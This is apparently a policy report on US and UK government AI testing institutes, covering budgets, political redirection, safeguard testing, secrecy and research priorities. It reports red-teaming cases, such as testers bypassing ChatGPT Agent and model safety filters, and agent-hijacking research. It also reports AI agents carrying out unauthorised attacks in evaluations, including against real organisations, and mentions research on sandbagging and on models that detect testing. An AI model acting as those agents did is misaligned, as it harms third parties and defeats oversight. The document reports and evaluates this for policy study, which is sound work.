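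The 2027 requests for CAISI, NIST's AI work and NSF's AI research add up to $755.2 million, but this counts CAISI twice because NIST's $73.0 million already includes it. About 87% of the total is NSF money, most of which probably goes to work other than measurement. These figures are also only requests, and Congress can change them.

Joint programmes cause more double counting. NSF helps run AI Forge, so a project there could appear in both NSF's and DARPA's figures. The £27 million for AISI's Alignment Project includes contributions from OpenAI and other partners, so it is not all British public spending.

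Budgets also leave out some valuable contributions. Companies that give CAISI early access to their models do so at no charge, and the centre could not buy that access elsewhere. By March 2026 CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers, according to slides from NIST (2026). These gave it privileged access to models before and after release, and permission to try to break their safeguards.

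Comparisons are more useful when they cover the same body over time, or bodies that do similar work. Comparing CAISI's budget with NSF's AI total, for example, reveals very little. CAISI and AISI both test frontier models, so the large gap between their budgets is informative, even though AISI also studies remedies and gives grants.

### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the six tasks he gave it, which include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, evaluating foreign systems and making voluntary agreements with companies. Most of these tasks would also have suited an institute focused on safety. Lutnick's instruction to help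 ensure American dominance of international AI standards was a clearer change.

A month later, the Action Plan gave CAISI its seventeen tasks. If CAISI had divided $10 million equally among them, each would have received about $590,000, enough to pay for two or three senior scientists at the salaries in NIST's budget, with nothing left for computing. CAISI therefore had to set priorities among the tasks the White House had already chosen.

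In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the order's effects. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July.

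The framework gives CAISI a strong reason to favour fast, automated tests, because a study in which volunteers work in a laboratory for three months cannot inform a decision due in 30 days. CAISI could still use slower studies to check whether the fast tests are any good, if it has staff to spare.

The "super intelligence" order followed on 29 September. In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the president told the executive branch to use the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and not to acknowledge the old one. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording Hendrix quotes includes no instruction to change the centre's testing. The practical effect is mostly confusion, since someone who searches NIST's website for "artificial intelligence" may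 now miss its latest guidance.

A change in who directs CAISI could matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier.

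A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This is reasonable, because a test result is of little use if it arrives after the decision. But leaders who work beside the president's advisers will probably hear more about the latest model release than about a measurement problem that could take three years to solve. CAISI is also small, so losing three senior people from its daily management could slow the research.

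### Two invitations to join a consortium

NIST has twice invited outside organisations to join its AI consortium, first in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) and again in May 2026. The two invitations share whole phrases, so the changes are easy to find. The right-hand column below combines the 2026 notice with NIST's current page for applicants.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
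| Name | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |
| What the new techniques and metrics should promote | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | "the development and use of AI" |
| Subject of the measurement science | "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" | AI, with neither adjective |
| How members will work | In an "open and transparent" hub | In a hub |
| Purpose of members' models and data | To enable safe and trustworthy systems | To enable the development of AI systems |
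| Policy behind it | President Biden's 2023 order and NIST's risk framework | A 2020 law, President Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan |

NIST also shortened its list of the expertise it wants. In 2023 the list had 17 fields. Ten of them remain, including metrology, governance, psychometrics and interpretability. NIST removed seven:

- AI safety;
- trustworthy AI;
- responsible AI;
- red teaming;
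- human-AI teaming and interaction;
- socio-technical methods, which study technology together with the people and institutions that use it;
- fairness.

It added one, security vulnerabilities.

NIST announced that the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote American technology. In 2023 NIST already hoped to encourage "even more extraordinary AI technological innovations", and its deputy director repeated almost the same words in 2026. The main difference is that in 2023 NIST presented innovation alongside protecting the public, and it has since dropped most of the protective language.

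NIST dropped the words "open and transparent", but the consortium had not been very open before. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without a public account of the old work, outsiders cannot compare it with the new work, so it is hard to say what was lost in the change of direction.

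### What happened to the technical work

Work in a field can continue after the field is removed from a list. The consortium's list no longer includes red teaming, but the centre, which now calls itself CAISSI, still lists manual and automated red teaming among its Agent Security team's activities. Its cyber team and its chemistry and biology team also continue to test models for dangerous abilities.

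The centre's research on agent hijacking continued even though its policy purpose changed. In January 2025, before Lutnick renamed the centre, its researchers published early experiments in which attackers hid instructions for AI agents. They had built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. By March 2026 the centre had built a system that searches for successful attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. It now uses the system to compare American and Chinese models. The researchers still needed realistic files and a good measure of an attacker's effort for this work.

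Some of the work that survived was still interrupted. NIST said in May 2026 that it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so members had lost time on a subject that both administrations considered important. According to the centre's careers page, updated on 30 September, none of its six teams is hiring. This may be because an agency cannot fill new posts until Congress funds them, but the 34 posts in the budget request are not yet evidence of a larger centre.

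Official support for work on bias and misinformation declined much more. The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations managing AI risks. In March NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. These organisations can still test for bias, but an employee who wants a budget for such tests will find it harder to cite the framework in support.

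NIST still does some work on both subjects. The consortium's BENGAL group works on misinformation, and the "B" in its name stands for bias, but it serves intelligence analysts. A method that stops a false report from misleading an analyst may also help a newspaper, but it won't show whether a lender's model treats two groups of borrowers differently.

Political values also remain part of the research programme. The plan asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and for censorship, and CAISI has published work on this. These evaluations raise the same problems of construct validity as a fairness test, because someone has to define a talking point and decide what counts as a neutral answer.

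A regulator could test hiring software for sex discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Researchers could test for political bias in much the same way, using pairs of requests that differ only in which country's government the user criticises. A government can change what such a test looks for and keep most of the method, provided it keeps the people who know how to use it.

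The losses are easier to see outside the government's own laboratories. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan wrote that the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 active NSF grants using political criteria, while the plan gave NSF large new duties in AI. Korpan is a critic of the administration, and the cancelled grants covered many subjects besides AI. In April 2026, the president dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board, according to the House Science Committee. Even if a new board restored a priority, which it could do in a few months, it couldn't bring back researchers who had already left the field.

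### Britain's new name and new prime minister

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers ruled out a focus on bias. The institute's technical programme changed less than the new name suggests. The agenda it published three months later still included research on keeping AI systems under human control and on whether AI could cause widespread disruption to society, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

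In the United States, a new administration took over an institute that its opponents had created. The UK's AISI has also outlasted the government that founded it, but it kept its original name until 2025 and its testing continued without a break. It has kept its new name under Andy Burnham, although the government merged its parent department in July 2026. A research team can continue its work without much disruption when its department changes, as long as it keeps its budget, staff and access to models.

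On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

If countries promise independent checks, AISI could get more work on control. Someone has to say what a check should include and how reliable it must be, and few public bodies have as much experience of this as AISI. The institute might then have to spend more time helping other countries and less on its own research, unless it gets more staff.

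The proposals may do less to improve AISI's access to models. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Parliament passes such a law, AISI will probably still depend on companies' willingness to share their models.

### Who should decide when research changes direction?

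Voters can't remove the scientists in a national laboratory the way they can remove a government. If those scientists could keep public money for whatever subjects they thought best, elections would have no effect on that spending, even though it involves political judgement. Technical expertise doesn't settle, for example, whether a million dollars does more good in a study of hiring software or a test for biological weapons.

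The 2023 priorities came from a president too: NIST wrote that the consortium would serve the "priorities and taskings" in President Biden's order. It would be inconsistent to call the 2023 list science and the 2026 list politics. Conditions also change, and an agency that kept its 2023 priorities would probably spend too little on AI agents now.

This argument supports a government's right to choose research topics, but it is a much weaker case for frequent changes of direction, because a measurement often becomes more valuable when researchers repeat it.

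Suppose a laboratory gives the best available model the same 200 tasks each year, and the scores are 30%, 42% and 55%. A new minister orders a different test, and the next year's best model scores 40%. Nobody can tell whether AI has improved by comparing that score with the earlier ones. If the laboratory also gives the new model the old test and it scores 66%, officials can see that the trend has continued. They also learn that 40% on the new test corresponds roughly to 66% on the old one, and they could make this comparison more reliable by giving both tests to several models.

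Running the old test for one more year is a small burden compared with losing the trend. The laboratory shouldn't keep it forever, since models will eventually solve nearly all the tasks and the scores will stop being informative. When metrologists replace an instrument, they deal with a similar problem by using the old and new ones side by side for a while.

Stopping a project early can also waste money, though less often than the project's supporters claim. Suppose a five-year study costs $1 million a year and will produce its main result in the final year. A new government considers cancelling it after three years. The $3 million already spent should not affect the decision, because the government cannot get it back. The government should compare the value of the finished study with what else the remaining $2 million could achieve. A study that looked like poor value at $5 million may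 be worth finishing for $2 million. A government that cancels every grant containing an unwelcome word does not make this comparison.

Frequent changes in government priorities also affect researchers who keep their grants. A young scientist who has seen fairness lose official support may avoid any subject that one party dislikes, even if the current government wants work on it. Governments may then have money to study a problem but few people who know how. There is no good estimate of how often this happens in AI measurement, but the effect is plausible and would not appear in any budget.

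A law that named CAISI's basic duties would make it harder for a new administration to close the centre or redirect it completely. If Congress also listed the risks to test, the list might be hard to change when a new danger appears, as the categories in the EU's contracts are. The House Science Committee passed a bill in 2024 that would have authorised a similar centre, and in June 2026 it passed several bills to support parts of the Action Plan or write them into law.

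Congress would do better to protect the parts of the work that every administration needs, such as statistical methods, repeated measurements and public records of past tests, and to leave the choice of subjects to elected officials. The boundary between the two would not always be clear, since a government could weaken research on bias by declining to collect the data that research needs. But Congress could require NIST to publish its reasons when it ends a measurement, and to run the old and new tests together for a year. This would cost little and would not prevent any government from changing course.

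## Does this research earn public trust and protect people?

Governments claim that testing AI protects the public and builds public trust. In its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described its role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". In its research agenda, it wrote that AI's security risks "must be addressed to build public trust and ensure safe adoption".

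Testing protects people only if it finds a real problem, someone with the power to fix the problem learns of it and acts, and the action reduces harm. Testing earns public trust only if people learn that it was sound, trust AI more because of it, and then use AI more.

### Tests that led to fixes

One of the best-documented cases dates from July 2025, when CAISI's specialists examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. They found two previously unknown flaws, but at first thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

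CAISI first concluded that the two bugs it had found were harmless. The team got past that conclusion because it included people who understood ordinary software security and people who understood AI agents.

Between May and August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforces its rules, and retraining some of its automated filters. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI tested each strengthened version of the safeguards.

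Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly reports that government testers repeatedly got past early versions of the company's filters for dangerous requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses one at a time, but redesigned the safeguard in response to one attack. A redesign is more useful than a patch if it also stops related attacks that nobody has tried yet.

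These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies want to show that voluntary cooperation works. But the companies also admit to embarrassing flaws, and OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger. The accounts are good evidence that government tests found real problems and that the companies acted on them.

These findings are weaker evidence that the public is safer. AISI's testers had help that no criminal would get, including a view of the monitoring system's reasoning and an exemption from OpenAI's bans. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards. Suppose government testers report 12 flaws. If the company would soon have found seven of them itself, and no real attacker could have exploited three of the others, the testing removed two lasting dangers and shortened seven. That is still useful, but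 much less so than removing 12 lasting dangers.

### Findings that changed less

The most drastic government action against a model in 2026 came in June, when export controls were imposed on Anthropic's newest models. The action followed a report by Amazon researchers, not a government test. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5, and got it to identify software flaws. The controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

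According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If this is right, suspending Fable 5 probably removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model.

CAISI later tested the old safeguards and a new filter. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and that the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make defensive security work harder.

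The 99% figure doesn't show whether this tradeoff is a good one. Suppose people send a million programming requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter stops 99 of those along with 0.5% of the rest. It would interrupt about 5,000 legitimate requests, or about 50 for every malicious one it stops. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, so the disruption to each user may be small. Whether that disruption is justified depends on how much damage the 99 malicious requests would have done.

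The episode also revealed a gap between learning of a problem and acting on it, since governments, as Anthropic points out, have no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they intervene. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easy the technique is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. But Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would have kept its model on sale, so a public laboratory would be a better author.

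Some findings have led to no visible change. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute's list of updates doesn't record any change to the model in response. The public can't tell whether OpenAI made one privately or used the finding in its work on later models.

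Companies have also responded unevenly to the weaknesses that AISI finds. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) relays AISI's conclusion that safeguards had improved, but that testers could still get past all of them and the level of protection varied between companies. Two months later, AISI announced an automated method that could defeat even the best-defended systems, so safeguards that pass current tests may need considerable work to pass later ones.

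Testing can also create danger. In AISI's cyber evaluation of 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action in 122 attempts at two challenges. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, no real-world harm resulted. Realistic conditions make a test more informative but also give a dangerous system more chances to do damage, so any estimate of the harm that testing prevents should subtract the harm it risks.

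### Whether harm has fallen

Neither company's account includes an estimate of how many attacks government testing has prevented. That number would be hard to estimate because an attack that never happened leaves no record, and an attacker blocked by one model can switch to another.

Switching is a particular problem for the US testing framework that followed the June executive order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI has found that two recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even perfect safeguards on a closed model might therefore keep a dangerous ability from attackers for only about half a year. That delay protects people mainly if software companies use it to fix the flaws that attackers would look for.

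Researchers could at least measure whether safeguards improve. A company could give the old and new versions of its safeguards to a fresh team of testers without telling them which is which. If the team got past the old version in 18 of 20 attempts and the new one in 5 of 20, the improvement would be hard to dispute. To find out whether harm also fell, researchers would need the company's records of misuse from before and after the change, and ideally its competitors' records.

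### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and often since, that more trust is a poor goal because people can trust those who don't deserve it. She thinks people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse trust to those who aren't. She describes trustworthy people and institutions as competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

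Suppose there are 100 AI products, of which 60 are safe, and the public can't tell which. People trust half of them, 30 safe and 20 unsafe. An advertising campaign then persuades people to trust 80 products, and with no better information they choose 48 safe and 32 unsafe ones. Trust has gone up by 60%, and so has the number of unsafe products people rely on. If good public testing had instead led them to trust 55 safe products and 5 unsafe ones, trust would have risen by only 20%, but people would be far better off.

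On this view, a finding that makes people trust a product less can be a success. CAISI published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. US Senator Ted Budd argued in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that such findings help businesses avoid unsafe models. The letter doesn't give evidence that any business switched, but the argument is sound, because a buyer can act on a published result even when the developer won't.

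The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith" when verifiable evidence could support them. O'Neill argues that people also need evidence they can judge. For example, a parent choosing a homework chatbot would learn more from one page by a competent tester with no financial stake in the product than from ten thousand pages of verifiable test transcripts.

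### Surveys and experiments

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They measured trust by asking how willing people were to rely on the output of AI systems and to share information with those systems. About 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly, so at least a fifth of the sample used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

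In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, use of AI had risen while trust in it had fallen, which is some evidence against the claim that trust leads to use. People may use AI because an employer expects it, or because it is quick and they can check the answer. Trust probably matters more where checking is difficult, as with medical advice, and an overall figure for use would not show this.

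About four in five people in the same survey said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurances such as human oversight, monitoring or independent verification. This is weak evidence that government testing earns trust, because few people would say that extra checks make them less willing to trust a system, and the question was about checks in general, not the work of any particular institute.

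American adults seem to care who tests AI systems. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 of them by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, about seven in ten said that independent experts should test the systems for safety. It is unclear whether they would count a government laboratory as independent.

Experiments can come closer to showing cause and effect. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) studied certification labels for AI through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people chosen to match the census. Labels significantly increased people's stated trust and their willingness to use AI. The effect was larger in high-stakes situations, which suggests people want outside assurance most where a mistake would harm them most.

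The interviews were less encouraging. A label could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less for worries about the system's performance, which CAISI and AISI measure along with safety. The study also asked about imagined situations, and people who approve of a label in a survey may ignore it in practice.

A label that raises trust may raise it in bad products as well as good ones. Researchers could test this by giving some people a reliable assistant and others a faulty one, then showing half of each group an accurate test result for their assistant. Suppose people who don't see the result follow either assistant's advice 60% of the time, while those who see it follow the reliable assistant 75% of the time and the faulty one 30% of the time. The result would then have improved people's decisions, even though it lowered average use from 60% to 52.5%.

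### Results and rules that the public cannot see

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

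CAISI still publishes some of its work. In July, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed leading American models on cyber tasks. NIST released CAISI's draft guidance on uplift in late November. The public can therefore read about some of CAISI's methods, but it sees much less of what CAISI finds when it applies them to American models.

The administration has also kept the rules for testing secret. By 1 August, it had finished its voluntary framework for examining models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

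Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's view that frontier models need rigorous testing, but that officials should not have the public's "blind trust". Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

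Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld 60 pages in full, including the seven-page framework. The government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, the privacy of internal deliberations and a law on sharing cybersecurity information. Most of the records were messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", the organisations cleared to use a model before its release. The government had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

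The security argument for secrecy is strong for some of this material. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, and a list of organisations with early access to powerful models would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets. It is harder to see why the whole framework has to be secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The government could presumably say which kinds of harm it tests for, and what happens when a model does badly, without revealing the test questions. The government maintains that it cannot reasonably separate any part for release.

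In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that it might have to withhold some portions. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They warned that secrecy could erode public trust and give the largest companies an advantage over smaller ones that had not seen the rules.

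Secrecy affects the official claims about protecting people and earning public trust differently. An unpublished test can protect people because the developer can fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July and described them in September, and describing them first would have been reckless. But an unpublished test can't help a hospital choose between two models or earn informed trust from people who don't know the results.

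An independent overseer, such as a congressional committee with security clearance, could partly fill the gap by reading the secret results and telling the public whether the testing was competent. Citizens would then have to trust the committee, so it would need a record of criticising the testers when they deserved it. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped.

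AISI has shown that a government tester can publish bad news about itself. Its report on the July incident was public by 5 August, about a week after the test ended. The report may have reduced readers' confidence in AISI's security, but it also gave them good reason to believe that AISI would tell them about the next failure.

### Finding faults while promoting adoption

Officials often present public trust as a way to increase AI adoption, and companies agree. OpenAI lists greater use of AI among the results of its work with the two institutes. Testing serves both aims when it makes a product better and people notice, but the aims conflict when a test finds a fault that the developer can't fix before the planned release, because disclosing the fault may reduce sales and hiding it may hurt people.

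If a tester gives in to that pressure, its approval soon loses most of its value. Suppose half of all new models are safe. A careful tester passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones, so a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. A tester that wants to encourage adoption passes 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones, so a model that passes has only a 58% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for an untested model. More models would pass, and adoption might rise until people learned that passing meant little.

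American car safety shows how a government can earn public trust and protect people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. People don't give up driving when one model does badly in the tests, since they can buy another. The agency can also require manufacturers to meet its standards, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on companies' cooperation.

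CAISI's closer ties to the White House make its independence less certain. ABC News reports that critics fear someone could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but more influence won't build public trust if the public can't see the findings. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's contradictory policies and susceptibility to outside interests have already undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

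One remedy is to separate testing from promotion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. The federation complains that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations companies produce or testers they select. That overlooks the work of CAISI and AISI, although companies decide whether to give those institutes access.

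A government that keeps AI testing and promotion in the same body could still judge its testers on how well they find faults rather than on adoption. It could count the serious faults they find before release and check how often models that did well in their tests later turn out to have serious faults. This would give testers a reason to look hard for problems, and the public could use the same record to decide how much to trust them.

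## How can anyone tell whether the right research was funded?

A laboratory can find serious faults every month and still have passed over a more useful line of research. Judging a funder's choices requires an estimate of what the rejected work would have achieved, which nobody can observe directly. People usually estimate this by scoring the problems, asking experts, or calculating how much better a decision would be if officials knew more.

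### Scoring importance, tractability and neglect

Foundations and charities often compare problems by their importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much of the problem extra work would solve) and neglect (how little others spend on it). Together these give an estimate of what one more dollar would achieve.

Suppose solving problem A would be worth $2 billion, and funders already spend $100 million a year on it. Solving problem B would be worth $400 million, and funders spend $2 million a year on it. Doubling the spending on either would solve 5% of that problem. An extra $1 million raises spending on A by 1% and solves about 0.05% of the problem, which is worth $1 million. The same money raises spending on B by 50% and solves about 2.5% of the problem, which is worth $10 million. The extra money is therefore better spent on B, even though solving A would be worth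 five times as much.

But B may have so little money because the people who tried it made little progress. If doubling its funding would solve only 0.5% of the problem, the extra $1 million would do no more good there than on A. A funder therefore has to find out why B has so little money. A government has a good reason to step in if every firm is waiting for another to pay, but probably not if several capable teams have already failed, unless something has changed since.

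Funders rarely publish scores like these. AISI's criteria, for example, cover how severe a risk is and whether government is the right body to deal with it, but not how much progress the funding would produce.

### A survey of 53 experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to fill this gap by asking researchers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. Each chose the fields they knew and gave the areas in them marks from 1 to 5 for agreement with two statements:

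- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25. The five highest-scoring areas were forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow (21.25), tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of cyber abilities (19.13). The three lowest-scoring areas all concerned general theory of how deep learning works, and the lowest scored 4.67.

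Some kinds of interpretability research ranked much higher than others. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to score. Tracing features and circuits inside a model ranked 60th, and the experts disagreed about it more than about almost any other area.

The exact order means little, because most areas had only a handful of ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to about 19.1, tying it for fourth place. O'Brien and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as directional. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to score, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Those gaps are due to which specialists replied and aren't evidence that these subjects matter less.

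Experts also tend to favour their own fields, and the survey's design made this hard to avoid. The team recruited many of the experts from among researchers whose papers it had used as examples of each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew, so specialists were in effect rating their own fields. If cyber specialists overrate their field by a full point and theorists overrate theirs by a tenth of a point, the ranking partly reflects that difference in bias. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can correct for this. But the low marks for deep-learning theory suggest that some specialists are hard on their own subject.

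Another weakness of the importance question is that experts rate only how strongly they agree that the research would reduce the risk of a disaster above a certain size. An area that might prevent 200 deaths can therefore score as highly as one that might prevent two million.

The limit of $10 million and two years also means that a government that simply funded the list from the top down would miss some of the work it is best suited to support. Access control, which keeps unauthorised people out of AI systems, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. It came 44th, just behind research on better ways to find out what people want from AI, which scored 3.6 for importance. O'Brien and colleagues think that areas like access control need larger programmes lasting several years, and that governments are well placed to pay for them.

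The survey didn't score neglect separately. The tractability scores probably reflect some of it already, since an expert who knows that a field has plenty of money may doubt that another $10 million would help. A funder who multiplied the scores by a measure of neglect would count that part twice.

### Two international assessments

Larger groups have tried to agree on priorities without scoring them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to an updated list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as AISI and the European AI Office. Chinese and American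 researchers therefore worked on the same list, although China is not in the governments' own measurement network.

The writers circulated a draft, revised it over several rounds, and kept the points with broad support. A minority view that turns out to be right is unlikely to survive that process. The method also produces a long, unranked list, so a funder with money for three projects still has to decide which three to fund.

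The 2026 version shows what the participants thought had changed in a year. They made societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse, a separate part of the agenda because incidents had kept increasing despite prevention efforts. They also gave more weight to three topics: models that anyone can download and modify, tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI.

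The participants also treated the severity of a harm and the need for more research as separate questions. On sexual images of children, they judged the science comparatively mature and said the main obstacles lay in standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. A funder who scored this problem only by severity might pay for another detection method when the money would do more good getting companies to use existing ones.

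Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence for governments, with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. They make no policy recommendations, but they name four gaps that recur throughout the subject:

- Developers often cannot predict which abilities a new model will have or how it will behave.
- Benchmark results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.
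- For most risks, nobody has systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.
- Nobody knows whether current safeguards will work on more capable models.

One study they cite shows why the second gap matters. Researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing a conspiracy theory. The warmer models scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have seen no difference.

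Bengio, Clare and colleagues also found little research on the long-term effects of talking to chatbots, on how risks vary between regions, and on whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. These are useful leads, but not every gap in the evidence is a priority, because some would cost a great deal to fill and wouldn't change anyone's mind.

These sources also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and sits on the Singapore steering committee. The 2025 consensus drew on the previous safety report and on research agendas from AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI also provides staff for the safety report's secretariat, although the writers had full control of the content. If AISI's programme matches the Singapore list, that may be partly because AISI's agenda helped shape the list, so disagreements between the lists and the programmes are more informative.

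### Comparing the lists with what governments fund

| Research | Rank in the survey (of 76) | Examples of government work |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities | 1 | AISI; Horizon Europe grants |
| Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | CAISI; AISI; AI Office contracts |
| Tests for deception and related behaviour | 3 | AISI's research on sandbagging |
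| Monitoring of AI agents | 4 | AISI; AI Forge |
| Tests of cyber abilities | 5 | CAISI; AISI; AI Office contracts |
| Security of groups of agents | 8 | AI Forge |
| Checking interpretability methods | 13 | AI Forge |
| Defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 51 | CAISI; AISI |
| Tracing features and circuits inside models | 60 | AI Forge, if it helps to explain causes |

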